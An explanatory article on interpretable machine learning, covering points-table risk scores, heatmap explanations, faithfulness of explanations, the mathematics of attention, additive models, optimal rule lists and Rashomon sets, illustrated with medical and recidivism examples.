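# Interpretable Model Architectures and Attention Weights as Explanations

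## What makes a model interpretable, and when is an explanation faithful?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how people can understand why a model gives a particular output. Some researchers build models whose calculations people can read. Others take a model that nobody can read, such as a deep neural network, and compute an explanation for it afterwards. Many neural networks, including large language models, use numbers called attention weights to weigh the parts of their input. These weights are puzzling because they are part of the model's calculation and also look like an explanation of it.

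A medical prediction makes the difference concrete. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, presented an algorithm that learns points tables from data. One of its tables estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, for patients referred for biopsy:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply bounded) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
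| Age 45 or over | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |

A 62-year-old patient whose lesion has an irregular shape and a spiculated margin scores 4 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 10 points, which the conversion line below the table translates to a 90.3% risk of malignancy. If the margin were circumscribed instead, the total would fall to 3 and the risk to 50.0%. The prediction depends only on the total, and each point multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 1.4.

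A neural network can answer the same question from the pixels of the mammogram. Developers often explain its answer by laying a heatmap over the image. Grad-CAM, a common method, combines the network's last feature maps with the gradients of the output to mark the regions that mattered most. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) reports heatmaps that highlighted the tumour directly in malignant cases that the network classified correctly, but acknowledges that Grad-CAM shows where a model focuses without explaining why it reaches its decision. A highlighted lesion is consistent with a network that relies on the ragged border, the density of the tissue, or some nearby artefact. A heatmap may also highlight the wrong region. Barnett, Schwartz and Tao (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, reported that other methods highlighted healthy tissue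 and confounding information.

With the table, the sum that explains the prediction is also the sum that produces it, so a doctor who thinks the margin is not really spiculated can strike out that line and read off the new risk. The heatmap comes from a second calculation about the first, and a doctor can't edit it to get a new prediction. However, the table requires someone to look at the mammogram and decide whether the shape is irregular, which the network does from pixels.

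### Models that a person can read

A model is interpretable by construction if its own structure lets a person follow how it reached a prediction, without a second model to explain it. A post-hoc explanation is calculated separately, after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable. Many post-hoc explanations are attributions, which give each input a score meant to show how much it contributed to the output. Others are sentences, similar past cases, or a small model that imitates the large one. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two approaches by whether the readable parts are on the computational path to the output. The points table is on that path, so changing one of its lines changes the patient's predicted risk. The heatmap is calculated separately from the diagnosis, so editing it has no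 effect on the result.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separated three senses of transparency that earlier papers had conflated. Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but no such guarantee exists for deep networks.

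A model can easily have one of these properties without another. A linear model with ten thousand named features may be decomposable, but it is too large for a person to simulate. A large decision tree is hard to grasp as a whole even when the path for one patient takes six questions, so Lipton suggested two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. So belonging to a particular class does not make a model interpretable. Lipton said that unwieldy rule lists and deep trees could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

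A decomposable model's weights can also mislead readers about the outcome it predicts. In Lipton's example, a linear model that predicts flu may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its features include old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. A reader can understand that weight correctly and still draw a false conclusion about vaccines. Similarly, FasterRisk produced another table from the same training data that subtracts 2 points for an oval shape and has no line for age 45. The two tables rank patients about equally well, with test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one). Each table shows exactly how it calculates a score, but neither explains cancer itself, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading their models as causal.

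### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that it is wrong to keep a more powerful model and explain it when the decision concerns something like bail, parole or treatment. Rudin builds readable models and co-authored *FasterRisk*, so the position is no surprise, but the argument does not depend on that background.

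It begins with the premise that an explanation matching the black box on every input would be equivalent to it and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the black box on some inputs. If an explaining model agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

Agreement on outputs does not show that an explanation is faithful either, because two models can compute the same outputs in different ways. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never takes race as an input. Rudin argued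 that the linear model could not show what COMPAS computes, and did not claim to know this herself.

An explanation can also be correct but leave out nearly everything of interest. Rudin shows two essentially identical heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute." Developers usually publish only the heatmap for the correct label, which hides the similarity.

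Black boxes also draw practical complaints. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. The score also ignores how serious the current charge is, an omission a judge would see at once in a points table but may never learn about from a black box. Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well.

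That rule applies only where such a model exists. Rudin believes one usually does for data with meaningful features, but that is a separate, disputed claim. The dilemma counts only against explanations that try to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as that deleting one particular word flips the output, can be exactly true of a model that nobody understands. Gao and colleagues grant that explanations based on such interventions are more trustworthy locally, but note that it is hard to combine many small causal facts into an account of what the model does overall. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends after-the-fact explanations in medicine against experts who doubt that the techniques are reliable enough for guidelines and standards.

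### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model used to reach its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that researchers often conflated the two properties, and argued that the confusion is dangerous.

Plausible explanations with no claim to faithfulness are easy to produce. For example, one model can be trained to make predictions and another to write justifications, using examples written by people. The second model learns to write what a person would say, but nothing in its training ties the text to the first model's calculations. Heatmaps can have a similar problem. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a test in which Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of digits with random labels,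 so that it classified no better than chance. Given an image of a zero, many heatmap methods still highlighted the shape of the digit. According to a later analysis, this result may reflect the structure of the network on that particular task, and it does not prove that a method ignores the trained weights in general.

Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but sound absurd. Lipton describes a model that assigned a lower risk of death from pneumonia to patients who also had asthma. "Asthma lowers the risk" accurately describes the model, but most doctors would reject it. The data produced this pattern because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who gets urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive. The implausible explanation was useful because it exposed this fault, which an explanation tuned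 to please doctors would have concealed.

Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false explanation. They conclude that researchers should not use human judgement to test faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model works, so their ratings can measure only plausibility. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Suppose a system highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will soon make better decisions by learning which kind of highlight goes with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach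 their goals, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also wrote that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method, and they used attention as their example. This warning hardly applies to a points table, where the sum is the entire model, but it matters a great deal for a large network with one readable component. But they thought a yes-or-no judgment of faithfulness was too strict, because an explanation simplifies the model and will always disagree with it on some input. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs.

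Most tests of faithfulness change something in the model or its input and measure how the output changes. An erasure test removes or replaces part of the input or part of the calculation. Leave-one-out deletes a single part of the input and records the change in output, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without its $i$-th part. The input gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, gives the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in that part; for a word, the derivative is taken with respect to the vector of numbers that represents it. If an attribution is faithful, erasing its highest-ranked parts should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those parts should nearly preserve it (sufficiency).

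As Jacovi and Goldberg made explicit, these measures assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", deleting either word may barely change the predicted rating, even though the model relied on the pair. A low leave-one-out score is therefore weak evidence that a word did not matter.

### The missing definition

Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability had no formal technical meaning, and the field has not agreed on one since. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. It sorts current models by Lipton's three headings, but Lipton used "algorithmic transparency" to describe training, while the 2026 paper uses it for models whose mathematical steps from input to output are open. Rudin doubts that a general definition is possible, because what helps a reader depends on the domain.

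*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proposes formal criteria for interpretability. It defines interpretability relative to a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and sets three conditions. First, the model's concepts must rise and fall with the user's, so enlarging an apple must also raise its score on the model's "size". Second, the output must not change unless the concepts do. Third, the model may combine concepts only in ways that the user can work through. Linear models and decision trees do not meet these conditions by themselves, because they rely on their inputs meaning what the user takes them to mean, as the points table does with "irregular shape". Barbiero and colleagues leave open whether their conditions are complete.

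### How attention works

Attention is a way for a network to build one vector out of many by a weighted average. It entered language processing as an addition to recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. After each word the recurrent encoder produces a vector $h_i$, the hidden state, from the current word and the state before it. A text of $n$ words thus yields $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and a classifier needs a single vector. The attention layer gives each state a score, for instance its dot product with a learned vector $q$:

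$$e_i = q \cdot h_i$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(e_j)}$$

Every weight is positive and together they sum to one. If the words "a dull film" receive the scores 0, 2 and 1, their weights are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The layer passes on the weighted sum of the states, and a final linear step with learned numbers $\theta$ and $b$ produces the prediction before any rescaling to a probability:

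$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \text{output} = \theta \cdot c + b = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,(\theta \cdot h_i) + b$$

Each attention weight $\alpha_i$ multiplies a value vector, here $h_i$. The value vector carries the information, and the weight sets its share. In this simple model, position $i$ adds $\alpha_i(\theta \cdot h_i)$ to the output. This term can be negative, although $\alpha_i$ never is.

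A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, drops the recurrent encoder and uses attention throughout. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector $x_i$ at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it. The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel, and every head multiplies the stream by learned matrices of its own to form a query, a key and a value:

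$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The score of token $j$ for token $i$ measures how well the key at $j$ matches the query at $i$, scaled by the length $d$ of these vectors. Softmax again yields the weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

In a model that writes from left to right, the sum runs only over the current token and those before it. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, and a further matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. The layer adds the results of all its heads:

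$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

A small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, then adds its own output to $x_i$, and the next layer starts from the new value. (Most transformers also rescale the vectors at each step, which the formulas leave out.) After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

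The recurrent classifier has one attention weight per word. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a text of 100 tokens produces 144 tables of weights, each with 100 rows and 100 columns. Anyone presenting "the attention" of such a model has to pick a layer and a head, or decide how to average over them.

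## Which models can be read directly from their formulas and rules?

The points table for breast lesions is a linear model with whole-number coefficients. A linear model predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of its inputs, $b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p$, and training chooses the constant $b$ and the coefficients $w_j$ that fit past cases best. Logistic regression, the version for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the same sum to predict the log-odds of an event with probability $p$:

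$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_jx_j)}}$$

Raising $x_j$ by one unit multiplies the odds by $e^{w_j}$, whatever the other inputs are. This makes a coefficient easy to read but limits what the model can express. Among pneumonia patients, very low and very high temperatures both go with a higher risk of death, and no single coefficient for temperature can capture that.

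### Additive models

A generalised additive model, a class that the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, replaces each coefficient with a curve. Later versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)\in S} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome and $S$ is the set of chosen pairs. The link function $g$ is the log-odds when the outcome is yes or no, and leaves $E[y]$ unchanged when the outcome is a quantity. Linear and logistic regression are the special cases in which every curve is a straight line and $S$ is empty. The reader gets one graph for each input and one heat map for each pair in $S$. To explain a prediction, the reader finds the patient's value on each graph and adds up the heights.

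The first additive models used splines, which are smooth curves assembled from simple pieces. The modeller sets the number of pieces and a penalty on wiggliness. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) points out that these settings directly affect both how readable the model is and what it can express. A stiff curve is easy to describe but may smooth over a real jump in the data.

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves from very small decision trees. Training starts from a constant prediction. The algorithm fits a small tree, using only the first input, to the residuals, which are the current model's remaining errors. It adds a small fraction of this tree to the first input's curve, $f_1$, updates the residuals and moves on to the second input. After the last input, it returns to the first and repeats the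 cycle, up to thousands of times. Since every tree splits on only one input, the trees for that input add up to a step-shaped curve. The software stores the curve as a lookup table, so a prediction takes only lookups and additions. Repeating the training on random resamples of the data gives an average curve with error bars.

The small fraction, or learning rate, determines how the model divides an effect among inputs that carry the same information. Suppose two columns of the data are identical. With a learning rate of 1, the first column would explain everything it could and leave nothing for the second. With a rate of 0.01, the first removes 1% of the explainable error, the second removes 1% of what remains, and so on, until they have split the effect almost equally. Nori and colleagues use a low rate so that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. But each column's curve is then only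 about half as high as it would be if the other column were left out.

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) proposed computing each curve with a separate small neural network. Each network receives one input, the model adds up their outputs, and training adjusts all the networks together. Readers don't have to understand the weights inside these networks, because a plot of each network's output over the whole range of its input fully describes the function, however complicated the calculation behind it.

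This advantage disappears quickly as terms take in more inputs. A function of two inputs can still be drawn as a heat map, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that explainable boosting machines leave three-way terms out of their global plots, although the software can fit them. The number of candidate terms also grows fast. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) explains that $D$ inputs form $D(D-1)/2$ pairs, which is 1,035 for 46 inputs and about 7.8 million for 3,956. The usual solution is to fit the single-input curves first, rank the pairs by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and keep the best few. *InstaSHAP* (2025) raises the question of when to stop adding higher-order terms. Each addition can improve the fit, but with enough of them the model is no more readable than a black box.

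### The pneumonia model

The asthma finding that Lipton cited comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the project also trained a system that learned readable rules, and one of those rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The doctors the researchers consulted thought the pattern in the data was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

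In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, the aggressive treatment behind this pattern. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The data therefore recorded a lower risk of death for patients with asthma under the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know the risk without that care, which is higher for these patients than for others.

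The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining without the asthma input, but they worried about patterns they had no way of noticing. For example, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The project chose logistic regression for the planned trial. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but a person could see the negative coefficient and change it.

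Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model had 46 curves and 10 pairwise terms. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means above-average risk. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until 50 and reaches about +0.35 at 86. The overall death rate was 10.9%, so if every other term is zero, the predicted risk is about 8.5% at age 45 and 15% at age 86.

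The asthma term was negative again. So were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the 1990s project had not flagged. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these two as well. A user can delete such a term or redraw it. Because the terms average zero, deleting one doesn't bias the predictions as a whole. The deletion has to come after training, because if the modeller removes the asthma column and retrains, the model may learn part of the pattern through correlated inputs such as chronic lung disease.

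Redrawing the term is difficult because the data do not show how high it should be. Learning the right height would mean withholding care from patients with asthma, so it has to come from medical judgement. Someone also has to notice the error. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous, but the same kind of error in the curve for an obscure blood test could look reasonable. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) makes expert editing a regular step, because a transparent model may still conflict with what experts know. It proposes training a full explainable boosting machine first and then removing or adding terms on expert advice, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

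Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on how people use the model. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) treats the unedited model as correct for a health insurer, who wants to know which patients will die given the care they normally receive. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to decide on treatment.

### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree applies a series of questions to a case, and each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The reader can see which questions led to the prediction. Classic algorithms such as CART pick the question that looks best at each step and never revise it, so a poor early question can lead to many extra branches below it.

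Later work searches for the best tree as a whole. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) minimises the share of training cases that a tree $T$ gets wrong, plus a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each of its $H_T$ leaves:

$$R(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i] + \lambda H_T$$

With 1,000 training cases and $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf must correct more than 10 mistakes to be worth adding. Most optimal-tree algorithms limit the depth of the tree instead of penalising leaves. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes the depth-limited problem as much easier to solve but less desirable, since nobody knows the right depth in advance and a shallow tree can still have more leaves than it needs. *Branches* (2024) penalises the number of questions. For yes-or-no questions, this is equivalent to penalising leaves, because the tree always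 has one more leaf than it has questions.

Numerical inputs make the search much larger. The 2021 method turns each one into yes-or-no questions by placing a threshold between every two neighbouring values in the data, so an age column with 60 different ages becomes 59 possible questions.

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first matching rule decides. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented an algorithm called CORELS that finds the best list and proves that no better one exists. From the data that ProPublica had collected on COMPAS, it produced this list for predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years:

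1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The list gives "yes" for a 22-year-old with two prior offences and "no" for a 24-year-old with the same record. It also gives "yes" for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, and "no" for a 19-year-old woman with three offences. A judge who objects to treating men and women differently can find the problem in the first line. A rule in the middle of a list is easier to misread, because it applies only to people the earlier rules don't cover. The third rule, for example, never applies to men under 21.

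CORELS minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each rule, and it uses branch and bound to avoid checking every possible list. It builds lists from the top down. Once a partial list has classified some cases, adding rules below cannot undo its mistakes about them. Suppose the best complete list so far has a score of 0.33, and a partial list of four rules already misclassifies 30% of all cases. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, every extension of that partial list will score at least 0.34, so the algorithm can discard them all. When nothing is left to examine, the best list found is optimal. On datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate rules, CORELS generally found the optimum within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

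The proof is relevant to Rudin's argument that no one should deploy a black box where a readable model performs as well. When a greedy algorithm produces a poor rule list, the cause may be the algorithm or the data, but if the best possible list is also poor, a modeller knows that this class of model is not enough. The guarantee covers only the training data, the chosen penalty and the candidate rules supplied to the algorithm, so the list may still not work for people outside the dataset.

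### Risk scores

A risk score is a logistic regression with few inputs and whole-number points, so a person can add it up by hand. Until recently, experts either chose the points themselves or fitted an ordinary logistic regression and rounded the coefficients. Rounding can badly distort the model. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the three largest effects equal weight and drops the other three inputs.

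Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoided rounding by searching directly among whole-number scores. Their method, RiskSLIM, solves

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + C_0\,\|w\|_0, \qquad s_i = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_{ij}$$

where $y_i$ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not, and every $w_j$ is a small whole number, for instance between −5 and 5. The first term is the logistic loss, which is large when the model gives a high probability to the wrong outcome. The second counts the inputs with non-zero points and charges $C_0$ for each. Users can add requirements of their own, such as a maximum number of inputs or a ban on negative points for a known danger.

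In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates a seriously ill patient's chance of having a seizure during continuous EEG monitoring. This monitoring records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

| Finding | Points |
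|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Periodic discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side, or independent periodic discharges on both | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| Any periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 Hz | 1 |
| Fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |

Consider a patient who has had a seizure before, and whose EEG shows periodic discharges on one side and brief rhythmic discharges. The score is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The published risks match a constant $w_0$ of −3, so the log-odds are 4 − 3 = 1 and the probability is

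$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

Without the brief rhythmic discharges, the score would be 2 and the risk 27%. The doctor can check both numbers at the bedside.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested the score on 2,111 new patients and compared the predictions with how many patients actually had seizures:

| Score | Predicted risk | Observed in the original 5,427 recordings | Observed in the 2,111 new patients |
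|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The predictions were generally accurate, but the predicted risk for a score of 2 is too low in both groups. This is hard to fix because each point multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7, so raising the predicted risk for a score of 2 would also change the predictions for the other scores.

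FasterRisk loosens this constraint by dividing the total by a multiplier $m$ before converting it to a probability. In the breast-lesion table, $m$ is about 3.1, so each point multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The algorithm first finds a good model with few inputs and decimal coefficients. It then swaps inputs to collect other models that fit almost as well, tries a range of multipliers on each, and rounds the coefficients one at a time to keep the loss low. This produces a collection of tables from which an expert can choose.

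### Correlated inputs

Two tables for the same breast lesions were almost equally good, which suggests that the data may support more than one readable formula. For example, if two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the formulas $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$ and $5x_1 - 3x_2$ give identical predictions. Someone could therefore understand one of these formulas correctly and still learn nothing reliable about $x_2$. A reader of the first would conclude that $x_2$ is irrelevant, while a reader of the third would conclude that it lowers the outcome.

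Curves make the ambiguity worse, because a model can replace one input with a curved function of another. Statisticians call this concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, demonstrated it on simulated data in which the outcome depended directly on three inputs, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$. They built $X_5$ as the square of another input, $X_3$, plus a little noise. A neural additive model had an average test error of 0.528 with the three correct inputs and 0.539 with $X_3$ in place of $X_5$. Because of random noise in the outcome, the lowest achievable average error was 0.5. With real data, nobody would know which set of curves was right.

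Some ambiguities have simple fixes. A modeller can add a constant to one curve and subtract it from another without changing any prediction, so most software forces every curve to average zero. A pairwise term can also absorb part of a single-input curve unless the modeller requires the term to average zero along each of its two inputs. Neither rule removes the ambiguity that arises when inputs carry overlapping information.

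One proposed remedy for overlap penalises correlation between the fitted curves during training. If two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model use only one, chosen arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues also tested the penalty on two strongly correlated inputs that acted partly together. A stronger penalty reduced the linear correlation between the curves, but they remained related non-linearly, so each input's separate effect was still unclear.

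A bank that wants consistent and checkable decisions can use any of the equivalent formulas, because each describes its own predictions exactly. But a scientist who wants to know which inputs matter should not rely on a single formula. In that case, Zhang and colleagues favour showing experts several models with nearly the same accuracy and letting the experts judge which inputs make sense.

### Models too large to follow

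Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, too many to examine one by one, so they looked at the six largest contributions for each of three patients. For the first patient, whose predicted risk was 93%, the top terms included 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

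This summary is useful, but its six terms account for a small part of the prediction. They add about 1.5 to the patient's log-odds, while going from the average risk of 8.9% to 93% takes an increase of about 5. The other 3.5 comes from the combined effect of thousands of omitted terms. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms cannot fully explain the prediction, and say that often fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. Even so, a doctor would have to read dozens of graphs to check the prediction, and many more to check the model.

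A model's size also depends on how it is written. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes how to convert an additive model with step-shaped curves into a decision tree. If the model has 10 inputs with 5 steps each, it fits on a page as 50 numbers. In the equivalent tree, any one patient passes through at most 10 splits, but the tree can have up to $5^{10}$ leaves, almost 10 million. The two forms make identical predictions, but only the additive form can be read as a whole. Trees have the advantage when an input matters only for some cases, because a tree can test it on one branch and leave it out of the others.

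### What the inputs mean

A formula shows how a model combines its inputs, but not what those inputs mean. In the pneumonia data, the risk curve for heart rate was high at very low and very high rates, as a doctor would expect, but flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no patients in that range. For 91% of patients, the recorded heart rate was 0. The hospital had apparently entered 0 whenever it considered the rate normal or did not measure it, so a reader who did not know this would misread 0 as a stopped heart.

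The same question arises with 2HELPS2B, because the researchers in the 2020 test treated any finding missing from the medical record as absent. Zero points could therefore mean that a doctor had looked and found nothing, or that nobody had written anything down. As with the breast-lesion table, a trained person has to judge the findings before anyone can add up the points.

Even a feature with a plain name can mislead outside the setting that produced the data. Ustun and Rudin's spam filter subtracts 5 points times the frequency of the word "George" in an e-mail. This rule makes sense only if the mailbox belonged to someone called George, and it would be useless for anyone else.

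A readable formula explains almost nothing if its inputs have no names. For example, a developer could fit a logistic regression to 500 numbers taken from inside a neural network that processes images. Every coefficient would be visible, and a reader could reproduce each prediction by hand, but a statement such as "input 212 raises the risk" gives a doctor nothing to check. The same is true of a decision tree that tests whether input 212 is above 0.3. Engineered inputs, such as a ratio of two sums of blood values, are partly interpretable, because a reader can trace them back to measurements but may not know what a high value means.

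### Associations and causes

Even when a model is small and its inputs have clear names and don't overlap, its curves still describe associations in the data. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which changes people's insurance and their willingness to seek care. They suggest that the second may arise because doctors treat the very old differently, or may be an artefact of the model, since the error bars are wide there. Readers can't tell from the curve alone which explanations are right. Caruana later advised being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, because they almost always come from human decisions or policies.

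These details still show researchers where to look. A black box trained on the same patients may contain the same jumps without anyone noticing. But finding a cause requires other evidence, such as an experiment or data on how hospitals treated each patient. Angelino and colleagues rule out using their lists to make policy, both for this reason and because the lists don't account for the harm from false positives and false negatives.

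## Do interpretable models cost accuracy, and do they help people?

On a large public collection of datasets, the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites this finding as evidence against the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate because they can express fewer patterns. A gap of less than 10% is acceptable for many purposes, but it could matter a great deal in medicine.

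Rudin and her co-authors go further than Hand, arguing in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that interpretable models do not generally lose any accuracy. They base this partly on their claim that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data (tables with a row for each case and a column for each measurement).

### The Rashomon set argument

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave a mathematical reason to expect accurate simple models. They started from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set of a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ contains every model in the class whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

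$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the average error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest error, and $\theta$ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If $\theta$ is 0.01 and the error is the share of wrong predictions, the set contains every model that makes at most one more mistake per 100 cases than $\hat{f}$. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in $\mathcal{F}$ that belong to this set.

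A large class of models can contain a simpler class, as linear models include points tables. If the Rashomon set of the linear models contains even one points table, an analyst can search only the points tables and still find a model nearly as good as the best linear one. The question is how likely the set is to contain a simple model.

Suppose the simple models were a random sample of the large class. If the large class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are in the Rashomon set, the chance that 526 randomly chosen models all fall outside it is about $0.99^{526}$, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% are in the set, the sample needs more than 5,000 models to make that chance equally low. A simple class is therefore more likely to contain a good model when the Rashomon ratio is high.

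In practice, simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. Another of their theorems assumes two conditions instead. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within some small distance $\delta$, and a small change to a model must cause only a small change in its error. The set then contains at least as many simple models as there are non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ that fit inside it.

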